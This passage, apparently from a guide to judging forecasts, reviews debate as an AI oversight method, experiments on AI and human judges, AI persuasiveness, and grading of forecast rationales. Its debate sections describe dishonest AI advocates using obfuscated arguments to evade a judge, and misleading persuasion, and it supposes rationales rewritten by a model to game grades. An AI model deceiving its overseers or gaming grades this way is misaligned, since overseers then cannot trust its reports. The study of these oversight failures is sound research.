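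Opponents do sometimes agree. In 2019 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ran a contest in which people with opposing views wrote joint essays. By one count, four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion, including the pairs on whether eating less slows ageing and on the economic effects of automation. The pairs on abortion and gene editing did not. Each pair in the contest had to produce a single text, while the institute's participants could finish with separate numbers.

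One critic of the institute's project thought the participants would have converged more if they had worked from published quantitative models, which they hardly mentioned. A shared model might have helped them see which assumption they disagreed about. But titotal and Lifland shared a model, including its code, and still disagreed about whether progress would accelerate.

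## Hearing opposing arguments before deciding

In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides tried to convince each other and mostly failed. In a debate, two advocates try to convince a third person, who then decides. The bus company could ask one expert to argue that the Northbridge tunnel will open to traffic by 31 December 2027 and another to argue that it won't, then decide after hearing both. Researchers have tested whether hearing a debate helps a judge who can't check the answer, but mostly on questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

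### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

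The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the tunnel can open only if the 900-page ventilation audit, which nobody at the bus company has read, lists no more than 50 defects. One advocate, who has read it, says there are 40 defects, and the other says there are more. The first advocate must then give a separate total for each half of the audit, say 25 and 15. If 40 is too low, at least one of these figures is too low, and the opponent says which. They divide that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single page, which the judge can read. An advocate who gave the true total can answer honestly every time, leaving the opponent no wrong figure to attack. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

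"AI Safety via Debate" argues that debate could, in theory, greatly extend what a judge can settle. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check one adviser's answer to a problem in the class NP, such as a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in many board games. The paper presents this only as an analogy, because real AI systems won't debate perfectly. It also reports a small experiment in which a program's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

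The argument assumes that the advocates can find each other's mistakes and that the judge can settle the last small question. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. The evidence must also be genuine, because narrowing the dispute to page 612 of the audit doesn't help if an advocate can forge that page.

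Sometimes even a skilled opponent can't find the mistake in an argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest advocate divides a false claim into many smaller ones. Only one of these is false, and neither side knows which, so the opponent can only guess where to attack.

### Experiments on questions with known answers

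Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can often ask questions. In many experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right only 50% of the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that, in earlier experiments, one- or two-turn debates between people about reading-comprehension questions did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

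In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, not the judges. Each debater had three turns of up to 150 words, and a program marked whether their quotations came from the story. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

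| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people who could read the stories got 89% on hard questions, so judges who had only a debate came close to that score. But a debater could help these judges just by quoting the right passage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, and debate beat consultancy on all of them when the adviser's side was random. Judges who couldn't see the source text also did better with a debate than alone, but results were mixed when judges could see everything the debaters saw. A bus company that can't read the audit may therefore gain more from a debate than one that has already read all the evidence.

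Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who sees the whole problem. Their AI judges decided whether a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles were correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only that model's defence of its answer. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

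The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critics in these pairings were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' objections instead of just summarising them.

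Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. A critic who knows no more than the bus company is unlikely to improve its decision. Elasky and colleagues also found that letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a full debate, and it takes less work.

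Debate has also worked better than consultancy in experiments with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about Covid-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for a similar test. The judges assessed claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Among judges who read a debate on their own, accuracy rose significantly from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from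 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges ended with the right answer, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started well below half, so part of its rise could come from unsure judges switching from one guess to another. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about 9 points, which could well be chance too. Together with the Covid-19 results, these results are reasonable evidence that debate helps people somewhat, but they don't support an estimate as high as 16 points.

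The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A bus company that wants an AI model to do the judging should therefore test that model first.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve the results further.

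### What carries over to forecasts

These experiments need questions with known answers so that researchers can count the judges' mistakes. The debaters in the story experiment had also read the text containing the answer, but nobody yet knows whether the Northbridge tunnel will open on time. Irving and colleagues observe that two advocates can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

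A forecast is only partly like a hidden coin. An advocate who has the records can show the bus company whether the contractor's last two projects ran late. Debate should help with facts like these, but it is less clear that it can help the company get from the facts to a probability.

Suppose 40 tasks remain before the tunnel can open, each has a 98% chance of finishing on time, and any late task would push the opening past the deadline. If the tasks are independent, the chance that they all finish on time is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The advocate arguing that the tunnel will open late has to say what will go wrong, but any task they name will almost certainly finish on time. If the debate narrows to that task, as it narrowed to one page of the audit, the judge will conclude that the tunnel is nearly certain to open on time.

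This resembles an obfuscated argument, except that both advocates may be honest. Halving the audit worked because a wrong total had to contain a wrong figure somewhere, but every figure in the list of tasks is right. Irving and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their method of checking a long simulation by debate works only if the simulation involves no randomness. The advocate would do better to argue about the whole list, and the judge would have to let the debate stay that broad.

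A verdict for one side, like an ArgLLM's true-or-false label, gives the bus company less information than a probability would. The company could instead have one advocate argue for 30% and the other for 60%, then choose its own figure.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested a more cooperative procedure on real forecasts. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, all resolved after the models' training data ended. Three AI models each gave a forecast with reasons, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and then revised their own. No model had to defend an assigned side. Some groups had three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and others had three copies of one model. The table gives the Brier score of each group's median forecast.

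| Group | Background information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all three | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Different models | Different for each | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all three | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each | 0.169 | 0.170 |

Only the change in the top row was significant (*p* = 0.014), and it narrowly misses significance after the usual correction for running four tests. The improvement of 0.009 is also small, about the same as the gap between the forecaster who said 10% and the one who said 20% in the earlier example. The copies had the same chance to reconsider and didn't improve, so any benefit probably came from reading a different model's reasoning. The experiment provides little evidence about whether models gain by pooling facts, because the background information did not improve their forecasts.

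The AI judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues showed a similar pattern when they discussed a debate they had read. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels made up of copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, and outnumbered judges gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one.

*FutureSim* (2026) reports that copies of DeepSeek V3.2 forecast slightly better when they could see the group's combined forecast than when they worked alone. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal, and the copies with access were already ahead before they had seen any group forecasts. None of these experiments tests whether having two advocates argue assigned sides would improve Brier scores.

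### When the more persuasive case is wrong

Debate can lead a judge to the truth only if the true side tends to be more convincing, as it was in the story experiment. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate when two equally skilled debaters worked from a text that a program could check, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. In consultancy, where the adviser had no opponent, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate.

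Adding detail to a forecast can also make it more convincing, even though it makes the forecast less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published an experiment with 115 people who had attended a forecasting congress in Istanbul the year before, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

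Together, these estimates break the conjunction rule, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. A question about oil had the same result. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in US oil consumption at 0.22%, but put the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%.

In the forecasters' defence, no individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may also have alerted people to a route to a diplomatic crisis that the other group hadn't considered, which would be a sensible reason to raise an estimate. The people who saw only the suspension would then have lacked imagination rather than logic. But a judge usually sees only one version as well. An advocate might say that night crews will finish the tunnel's wiring in spring, inspectors will approve it in August and the minister will cut a ribbon in November.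 Each detail makes an on-time opening easier to picture, yet this exact sequence is less likely than an on-time opening of any kind.

AI systems may be especially good at producing convincing cases. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had members of the public rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The effects faded, and after five to ten months the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

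The study did not measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate, because agreement with a policy has no right answer to score it against. The researchers did check the facts that the persuaders cited. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). However, nobody in these conversations argued the other side, and an opponent might have pointed out some of the false claims.

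### Safeguards for the judge

The bus company can start by giving both advocates the same number of words. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the elite debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. AI judges need a word limit too, because Khan and colleagues found that they favoured longer arguments even when these were worse. This preference also matters when people grade rationales. A word limit removes an unfair advantage, but these results don't show that it makes a judge more accurate. It may even hurt the side with the truth, because a one-sentence false claim can take three sentences to refute.

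The judge should also insist on checked quotations. In the story experiment, an AI judge was less accurate when the debaters could not present them. It did best when it saw only quotations, so the debaters' own words seem to have helped the wrong side more than the right one. Marking quotations as checked or unchecked doesn't fully solve the problem, because AI judges sometimes believed the unchecked ones despite instructions not to.

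A genuine quotation can mislead too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An advocate could quote the page of the audit that praises the fans and leave out the page about the smoke detectors, and the best protection against this is an opponent who has read the whole audit.

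The judge can guard against a vivid story by estimating the chance of each part before the chance of the whole. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When they also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before estimating the combination, only 31% made the mistake. Asking for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage reduced the errors to 25%, and both changes together reduced them to 11%. These were students without statistical training answering a simple question, so the benefit for professional forecasters may be different. For the tunnel, the judge would estimate the chances of finished wiring and an August approval before considering the full story of the November opening.

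Finally, the judge should write down a probability before hearing either side and another afterwards. Carro and colleagues recorded both answers, so they could see that the judges who scored 57.6% after the debate had started at 41.3%. However, they did this to measure the effect of debate, and did not test whether writing down a first answer improves the second. Doing so might even make some people reluctant to change their minds.

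Judges' confidence after the debate is some guide to which verdicts to trust. In the same study, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all the judges in that analysis. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75%. When Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on checked quotations, the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time.

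For forecasts, the judge can also use the two recorded probabilities to check later whether listening helped. If the bus company keeps both probabilities for every forecast it hears argued, it can compare their average Brier scores once the outcomes are known.

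## Grading the rationale before and after the outcome

Suppose two forecasters with no track record both give the Northbridge tunnel a 45% chance of opening to traffic by 31 December 2027. One cites the finished boring, the contractor's two late projects and the slow safety inspections. The other writes, "The ministry never finishes anything on time, so this won't happen." Most readers would trust the first forecaster more, and researchers have tested whether such impressions predict accuracy. A judge can grade a rationale immediately or after the outcome is known. Waiting makes omissions easier to see but makes it harder to grade fairly.

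### How Explanation Quality Markers work

*Explanation Quality Markers* (EQMs) are sixty patterns of reasoning that a language model checks for in a rationale. Karvetski and colleagues drew them from research on judgment and from tournament forecasters' training. They described each pattern in a sentence or two and predicted whether it would accompany better forecasts, worse ones or neither. For example, they expected better forecasts to accompany *Statistical Reasoning*, which covers the use of past cases and data, and worse ones to accompany *Simplification Bias*, which means reducing a complicated question to a simple one.

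The model, usually GPT-4o, reads the question, its resolution criteria, the forecast and the rationale. It scores each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. The first tunnel rationale would probably get a 2 for *Fact Based*. The second would probably get a 2 for *Extreme Confidence* and another for *Forecast and Rationale Misalign*, because "this won't happen" doesn't fit a forecast of 45%.

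A regression then turns the scores into a single grade:

grade = *b*₀ + *b*₁*s*₁ + *b*₂*s*₂ + … + *b*₅₀*s*₅₀.

Each *s* is a pattern's score, rescaled so that all patterns vary by the same amount, and each *b* is a weight. The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, such as breaking a problem into parts and questioning a source's reliability, which left fifty. They fitted the weights to the accuracy of past forecasts using LASSO, a method that sets the weights of unhelpful patterns to zero. For single forecasts, 19 patterns kept a nonzero weight. Agreement between the forecast and its rationale raised the grade most, and extreme confidence lowered it most.

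The grade is therefore a prediction of accuracy, based on how forecasts with similar rationales turned out. A high grade doesn't mean that the argument is valid or that the facts are true. GPT-4o doesn't look up whether the contractor's last two projects ran late, so a forecaster who invented that record could get the same grade as one who had checked it.

### How well the grades predict accuracy

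The main test used 55,463 rationales from the ACE tournament. Karvetski and colleagues took each person's first rationale on a yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. Half of these rationales had 35 words or fewer. They measured accuracy by how far a forecast's Brier score beat the crowd's, and they always graded rationales with weights fitted to other data.

The grades correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. They correlated at 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season, among those who had written at least ten rationales. The corresponding correlations for older text-analysis programs, which mostly look for particular kinds of words, were 0.06 and 0.39.

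With a correlation of 0.19, a grade is only weak evidence of a single forecast's accuracy. If grades and accuracy both follow bell-shaped curves, the better-graded of two forecasts will be the more accurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.51, the better-graded of two forecasters will be the more accurate one about 67% of the time.

Luck keeps the correlation low even for an excellent grader. In the earlier example, forecaster A says 10% and forecaster B says 20% about events with a true chance of 10%. Suppose the crowd says 15%. B then beats the crowd every time one of the events happens, so even a grader who could always tell A's forecasts from B's would have a correlation of only about 0.16 with this measure of accuracy. A grader with a correlation of 0.19 may therefore be a fairly good judge of reasoning, but the bus company still can't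 conclude much about its one tunnel forecast from one grade.

A rationale's grade predicts accuracy mainly when the grade is low. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by grade, Brier scores in the lowest group averaged 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and those in the third-lowest group averaged 0.04 worse. Scores improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The bus company could treat a very low grade as a reason to set a forecast aside, but it shouldn't use grades to choose between two decent rationales. A low grade also doesn't show whether 45% is too high or too low, so the company can only rely more on other evidence, such as how often comparable tunnels open on time.

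The researchers also compared EQMs with other signs of skill by fitting the weights in one season and testing them in the next. The table gives the average correlations with accuracy.

| What the judge knows | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's accuracy last season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| EQM grade | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Size of the forecaster's updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
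| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text analysis | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

EQM grades predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than past accuracy did, but past accuracy was clearly the best way to rank forecasters. Some of that 0.70 may reflect steady activity rather than skill, because this test multiplied each person's average accuracy by the share of questions they had answered. Still, when a good record is available, a judge should give it more weight than the rationale.

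EQMs are most useful when a forecaster has no track record. The bus company could ask a new forecaster to explain ten forecasts this week and grade the explanations without waiting for any outcomes. It would need several rationales, because the higher correlations for forecasters come from averaging grades over at least five or ten rationales each. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since grading all 55,463 rationales cost about $400.

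The grades were less useful for crowd forecasts. Keeping only the best-graded of the first thirty forecasts on a question barely improved the median, probably because outlying forecasts already have little effect on a median. Choosing the forecasters with the best grades overall helped more.

GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of the events of 2011 to 2015, so it could have marked down rationales because their forecasts had turned out wrong. To check this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to 42,809 rationales from a newer study, whose 24 questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so memorized outcomes don't seem to explain the main result.

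The scores depend on how the model is asked for them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present. But when GPT-4o scored each pattern separately, instead of all sixty together, only 60% of its scores stayed the same. It then found clear disagreement between the forecast and the rationale in 497 of 500 cases, although it had found at least some agreement in nearly all rationales when scoring the patterns together. Anyone who shortens the list of patterns should therefore test the new version against known outcomes before relying on it.

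### What human raters reward

The bus company might prefer to have experienced people read the rationales. In the last season of ACE, forecasters who had already made their own forecasts on the same questions rated other people's rationales for usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings each. The average rating correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the EQM grade. At the level of forecasters, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50, but with only 141 people that difference could be chance.

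The raters strongly favoured long rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its rating and −0.03 with its accuracy. Raters also favoured factual rationales, which did tend to go with better forecasts, but they gave this more weight than it deserved. AI judges in the debate experiments had a similar preference for length, so replacing human raters with a model and simply asking it which rationale is better may not remove this bias.

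Individual raters often disagreed. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.33. When the researchers divided the ratings into high and low, the pairs agreed 69% of the time. This disagreement does little to explain why the ratings predicted accuracy so poorly, because each rationale had about 11 ratings on average, and averaging that many removes most of the noise. By the standard formula, removing the rest would raise the correlation with accuracy from 0.07 to only about 0.08. As a group, the raters had fairly stable preferences, but these had little to do with accuracy.

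The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the human raters, because only GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability. A rater needs to see the forecast to tell whether the rationale fits it, and that fit was the pattern that raised the EQM grade most. Some of the gap between 0.07 and 0.23 may therefore come from what the raters were shown rather than how well they judged it.

In the newer study, participants rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. For single forecasts, these ratings correlated slightly better with accuracy than EQMs did (0.19 compared with 0.16), but for forecasters, EQMs still did better (0.46 compared with 0.33). It is unclear why the human ratings improved so much, but the questions asked for quantities instead of probabilities, and helpfulness may be better to ask about than adherence to a checklist. Participants still preferred longer rationales,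 with a correlation of 0.53 between their ratings and the square root of word count.

These results suggest using both kinds of grade where possible. In the newer study, the human ratings and EQM grades correlated at only 0.26, so they mostly measured different things. The best weighted combination of the two would have correlated at about 0.22 with the accuracy of single forecasts. But in the ACE data, adding the human ratings to the EQM grade would have gained almost nothing.

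### Rationales written to get a good grade

The forecasters in the ACE tournament wrote their rationales years before anyone proposed EQMs, but a forecaster who knows about the markers can write to suit them. The forecaster who wrote "this won't happen" could ask a language model to remove the certainty, mention the deadline and add an argument on the other side. The new rationale would fit the 45% forecast and probably get a much better grade, but the forecast would be no more accurate. Human raters would be even easier to please, since writing more might be enough.

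Karvetski and colleagues did not test this kind of gaming. The closest evidence comes from a randomised experiment during ACE in which some forecasters received training in probability. Among forecasters new to a season, the 214 with training scored higher than the 199 without it on five patterns, including *Statistical Reasoning* and *Fact Based*, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

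This shows that people can learn to display some of the markers without forecasting better, but not that they can raise the overall grade in the same way. Four of the five patterns had no weight in the grade, and *Statistical Reasoning* had almost none, so the training may hardly have changed the grades. Unchanged grades would have been correct, since the forecasts hadn't improved. A proper test would pay forecasters for high grades and check whether the grades still correlated with accuracy.

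The correlations found for human forecasters may not hold for AI systems. EQMs are mainly useful for identifying weak rationales, and human forecasters often write only a couple of hasty lines. A current language model can easily write a balanced, factual paragraph for any forecast, including a bad one. If nearly all its rationales look good by these standards, EQMs will barely distinguish between them.

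*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, Prophet Arena, that would suit such a test. The benchmark gives every model the same news and market prices and asks for probabilities with a short rationale. It had 1,367 resolved events by October 2025. Its scores use only the probabilities, but anyone with the rationales could check whether better-graded ones came with better forecasts. Differences in access to news could not explain the result, because all the models had the same information.

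A grade for reasoning can also be high when the answer is wrong. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) presents a system that writes out its reasoning about a series of measurements, such as sales over time, before it answers a question or makes a forecast. GPT-5.4 graded the reasoning from 1 to 5. On questions about interpreting the data, the average grade was 4.90 when the answer was right and 4.43 when it was wrong. The paper also warns that a high grade does not show whether the reasoning produced the answer, so a judge has to test a rationale's faithfulness separately.

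Another weakness of EQMs is that they record which patterns appear in a rationale but not how its reasons connect. A forecaster could mention how often comparable tunnels open late and then ignore that rate. *FORECAST2023* (2024) describes a collection of forecasting rationales whose argument structure was marked partly by a program and then in more detail by hand, to find out which features of an argument lead to better forecasts. A grade based on structure might be harder to raise by adding a sentence or two, although a language model could presumably learn to write well-structured arguments for bad forecasts.

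### Comparing the reasons with what happened

Once the tunnel has opened or missed its date, the judge can compare the forecaster's reasons with the events that mattered. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI forecasters in a backtest of 345 questions. Each question has a simulated date, usually halfway between its opening and its resolution, and the AI system can search only articles from before that date. The system gives an answer with a probability and, in some versions of the test, a graph of the events it expects to influence the outcome.

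The answer, the sources and the expected events then get separate scores. This is sensible, because a system might get the right answer from memory or find excellent sources and misread them. The answer gets an accuracy score and, on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, a Brier score. The other two main scores are

source precision = cited sources that are also in the hindsight collection ÷ all cited sources, and

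key-event recall = key events that the forecaster named ÷ 5.

Both depend on a *hindsight graph*, a map of the events that led to the outcome. After the question resolves, one AI agent gathers articles and writes an explanation of what happened. A second agent turns the explanation into a graph of more than ten dated events, supported by at least twenty articles. The second agent also rates each event's influence on the outcome and its own confidence in that rating, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two numbers. The five events with the highest products are the key events.

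The forecaster gets credit for a key event only if the forecaster's description of it has similar wording and a date within seven days. Suppose the tunnel's ventilation fails inspection on 20 June 2027. A forecaster who had written in 2026 that it would fail around 10 June would get no credit, although most people would call this impressive foresight.

Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions, leaving out for each model any question that opened before its training data ended. The table averages results over the remaining 525 model-question pairs.

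| What the AI system could do | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 58.7% | – | – |
| Draw a causal graph from memory | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and draw a graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search and draw a graph one day before resolution | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Use the live web | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Search improved accuracy by about 10 points and helped all six models. Adding a causal graph then lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and all six models did worse. The models answered largely the same questions, so their results aren't independent, but they don't support the idea that drawing a causal graph improves a forecast. Chi and colleagues suggest that the graphs help models identify relevant events, but that the models still struggle to turn conflicting evidence into a probability. The experiments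 with ArgLLMs also found little or no gain in accuracy from setting out arguments.

A recall of 9.8% means that the systems named about one key event for every two questions. Some of the misses were only differences in wording, since a more flexible matching method raised the figure to 14.2%. A system with live web access could probably read about what had happened by the time of the test, and it got 88.8% of the answers right but named only 10.5% of the key events. This suggests that a low score often means a system chose different events from the graph's author, not that it reasoned badly.

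Errors in the hindsight graphs add to the problem. Human reviewers checked 492 of the events and accepted 336, or 68%. They rejected 113 for factual errors. In 60 the cited article didn't support the event, in 27 the date was wrong, and in 26 the event seemed to be fabricated. If the key events were as unreliable as the rest, each set of five would contain about one with such an error. The reviewers also didn't check every causal link or the influence ratings used to choose the key events. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that these are approximate.

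When the systems could search and draw a graph, key-event recall was only slightly higher for right answers (10.8%) than for wrong ones (8.0%). Source precision differed more, at 62.6% and 48.0%. Citing many articles that turn out to be irrelevant may therefore be a better sign of a wrong answer than failing to name particular events. But the gap in source precision almost disappeared when the systems could search without drawing a graph, so this sign may not be reliable in other settings.

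### Good reasoning about an unlikely outcome

Even an accurate hindsight graph can give a sound forecaster a bad score. Suppose that by October 2027 the ventilation has passed inspection and the contractor has hired extra crews, so a forecaster gives the tunnel an 80% chance of opening on time. In November, a once-in-200-years storm floods it. The key events in the graph are now the storm, the pump failure and the wiring damage. The forecaster named none of these, so they score zero for reasoning. Someone who had predicted the flood because of a dream would get credit for the storm.

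The graph shows only the events that happened, but the forecaster had to consider all those that might have happened. On a single question, the reasoning score therefore depends on luck, just as the Brier score does. Over hundreds of questions the luck partly averages out, because people who name likely events will be right more often than people who name unlikely ones. A judge who sees bad scores for both the outcome and the reasoning on one question may count them as two pieces of evidence against the forecaster, when the same chance event, such as a storm, caused both.

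Key-event recall is also unfair to forecasters who rely on base rates. Someone who says that 30% of comparable tunnels open on time, and sees no reason to treat this one differently, may have an excellent argument but would get zero recall because it names no future events. EQMs slightly raise a forecaster's grade for this kind of reasoning and lower it for looking only at the details of the case. A forecaster can seek a high recall by listing as many specific events as possible, since the score has no penalty for events that never happen. Chi and colleagues report separately how many of the predicted events were key events, and a judge should look at both figures.

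People similarly judge past decisions by how they turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon had to decide whether to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. With the same information available beforehand, people rated the thinking behind such decisions more highly when the result was good. They did so even though those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings.

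Knowing about the bias is therefore not enough to prevent it. People who build a hindsight graph are also exposed to it, because they start from a known outcome and look for what led to it. The human reviewers of the WorldReasoner graphs read an explanation of the outcome before judging whether each event was relevant, so they may have rated some events as more important than anyone reasonably could have beforehand.

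One remedy is to give credit for any reason that was sound at the time. *TFRBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts of numerical series, uses a language model as a judge to compare a forecaster's reasoning with a reference version. The judge can give high marks to a forecaster who names different events from the reference, provided those events were valid to consider beforehand and explain the forecast. This seems fairer than requiring a match, but it relies more on the judge's assessment, and the outcome may still bias a judge that has access to it.

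A safer procedure for the bus company is to grade the rationale before the outcome and keep that grade. Afterwards, the company can ask what the forecaster could have found out at the time. If the ministry had published a warning about the pumps in 2026, the forecaster should have mentioned it, and the company has good reason to lower the grade. If nobody could have known about the storm, the grade should stand.

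Even when the grade stands, the outcome is some evidence about the forecaster. Suppose sound reasoners give the actual outcome more than a 50% chance on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and poor reasoners do so on 60%. The company has read the rationale and thinks there is an 80% chance that the forecaster reasons soundly. A miss should lower that to about 71%, and a success should raise it to about 83%. The change should be even smaller for a forecast of 45%, which is close to even odds.

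| | Forecast leaned the right way | Forecast leaned the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasoning** | Trust the forecaster slightly more. Check whether events went roughly as the reasons suggested, because the forecaster may have been right for other reasons. | Trust the forecaster slightly less. Look for information that was available at the time and missing from the rationale. If there was none, keep the original grade and add the miss to the record. |
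| **Bad reasoning** | Don't raise the grade. The forecaster may have been lucky or may know something the rationale left out, so ask. If the successes continue over many questions, trust the record over the grade. | Trust the forecaster less and point out the mistake in the reasoning. Don't assume that it caused the miss, because a better argument might have led to the same forecast. |
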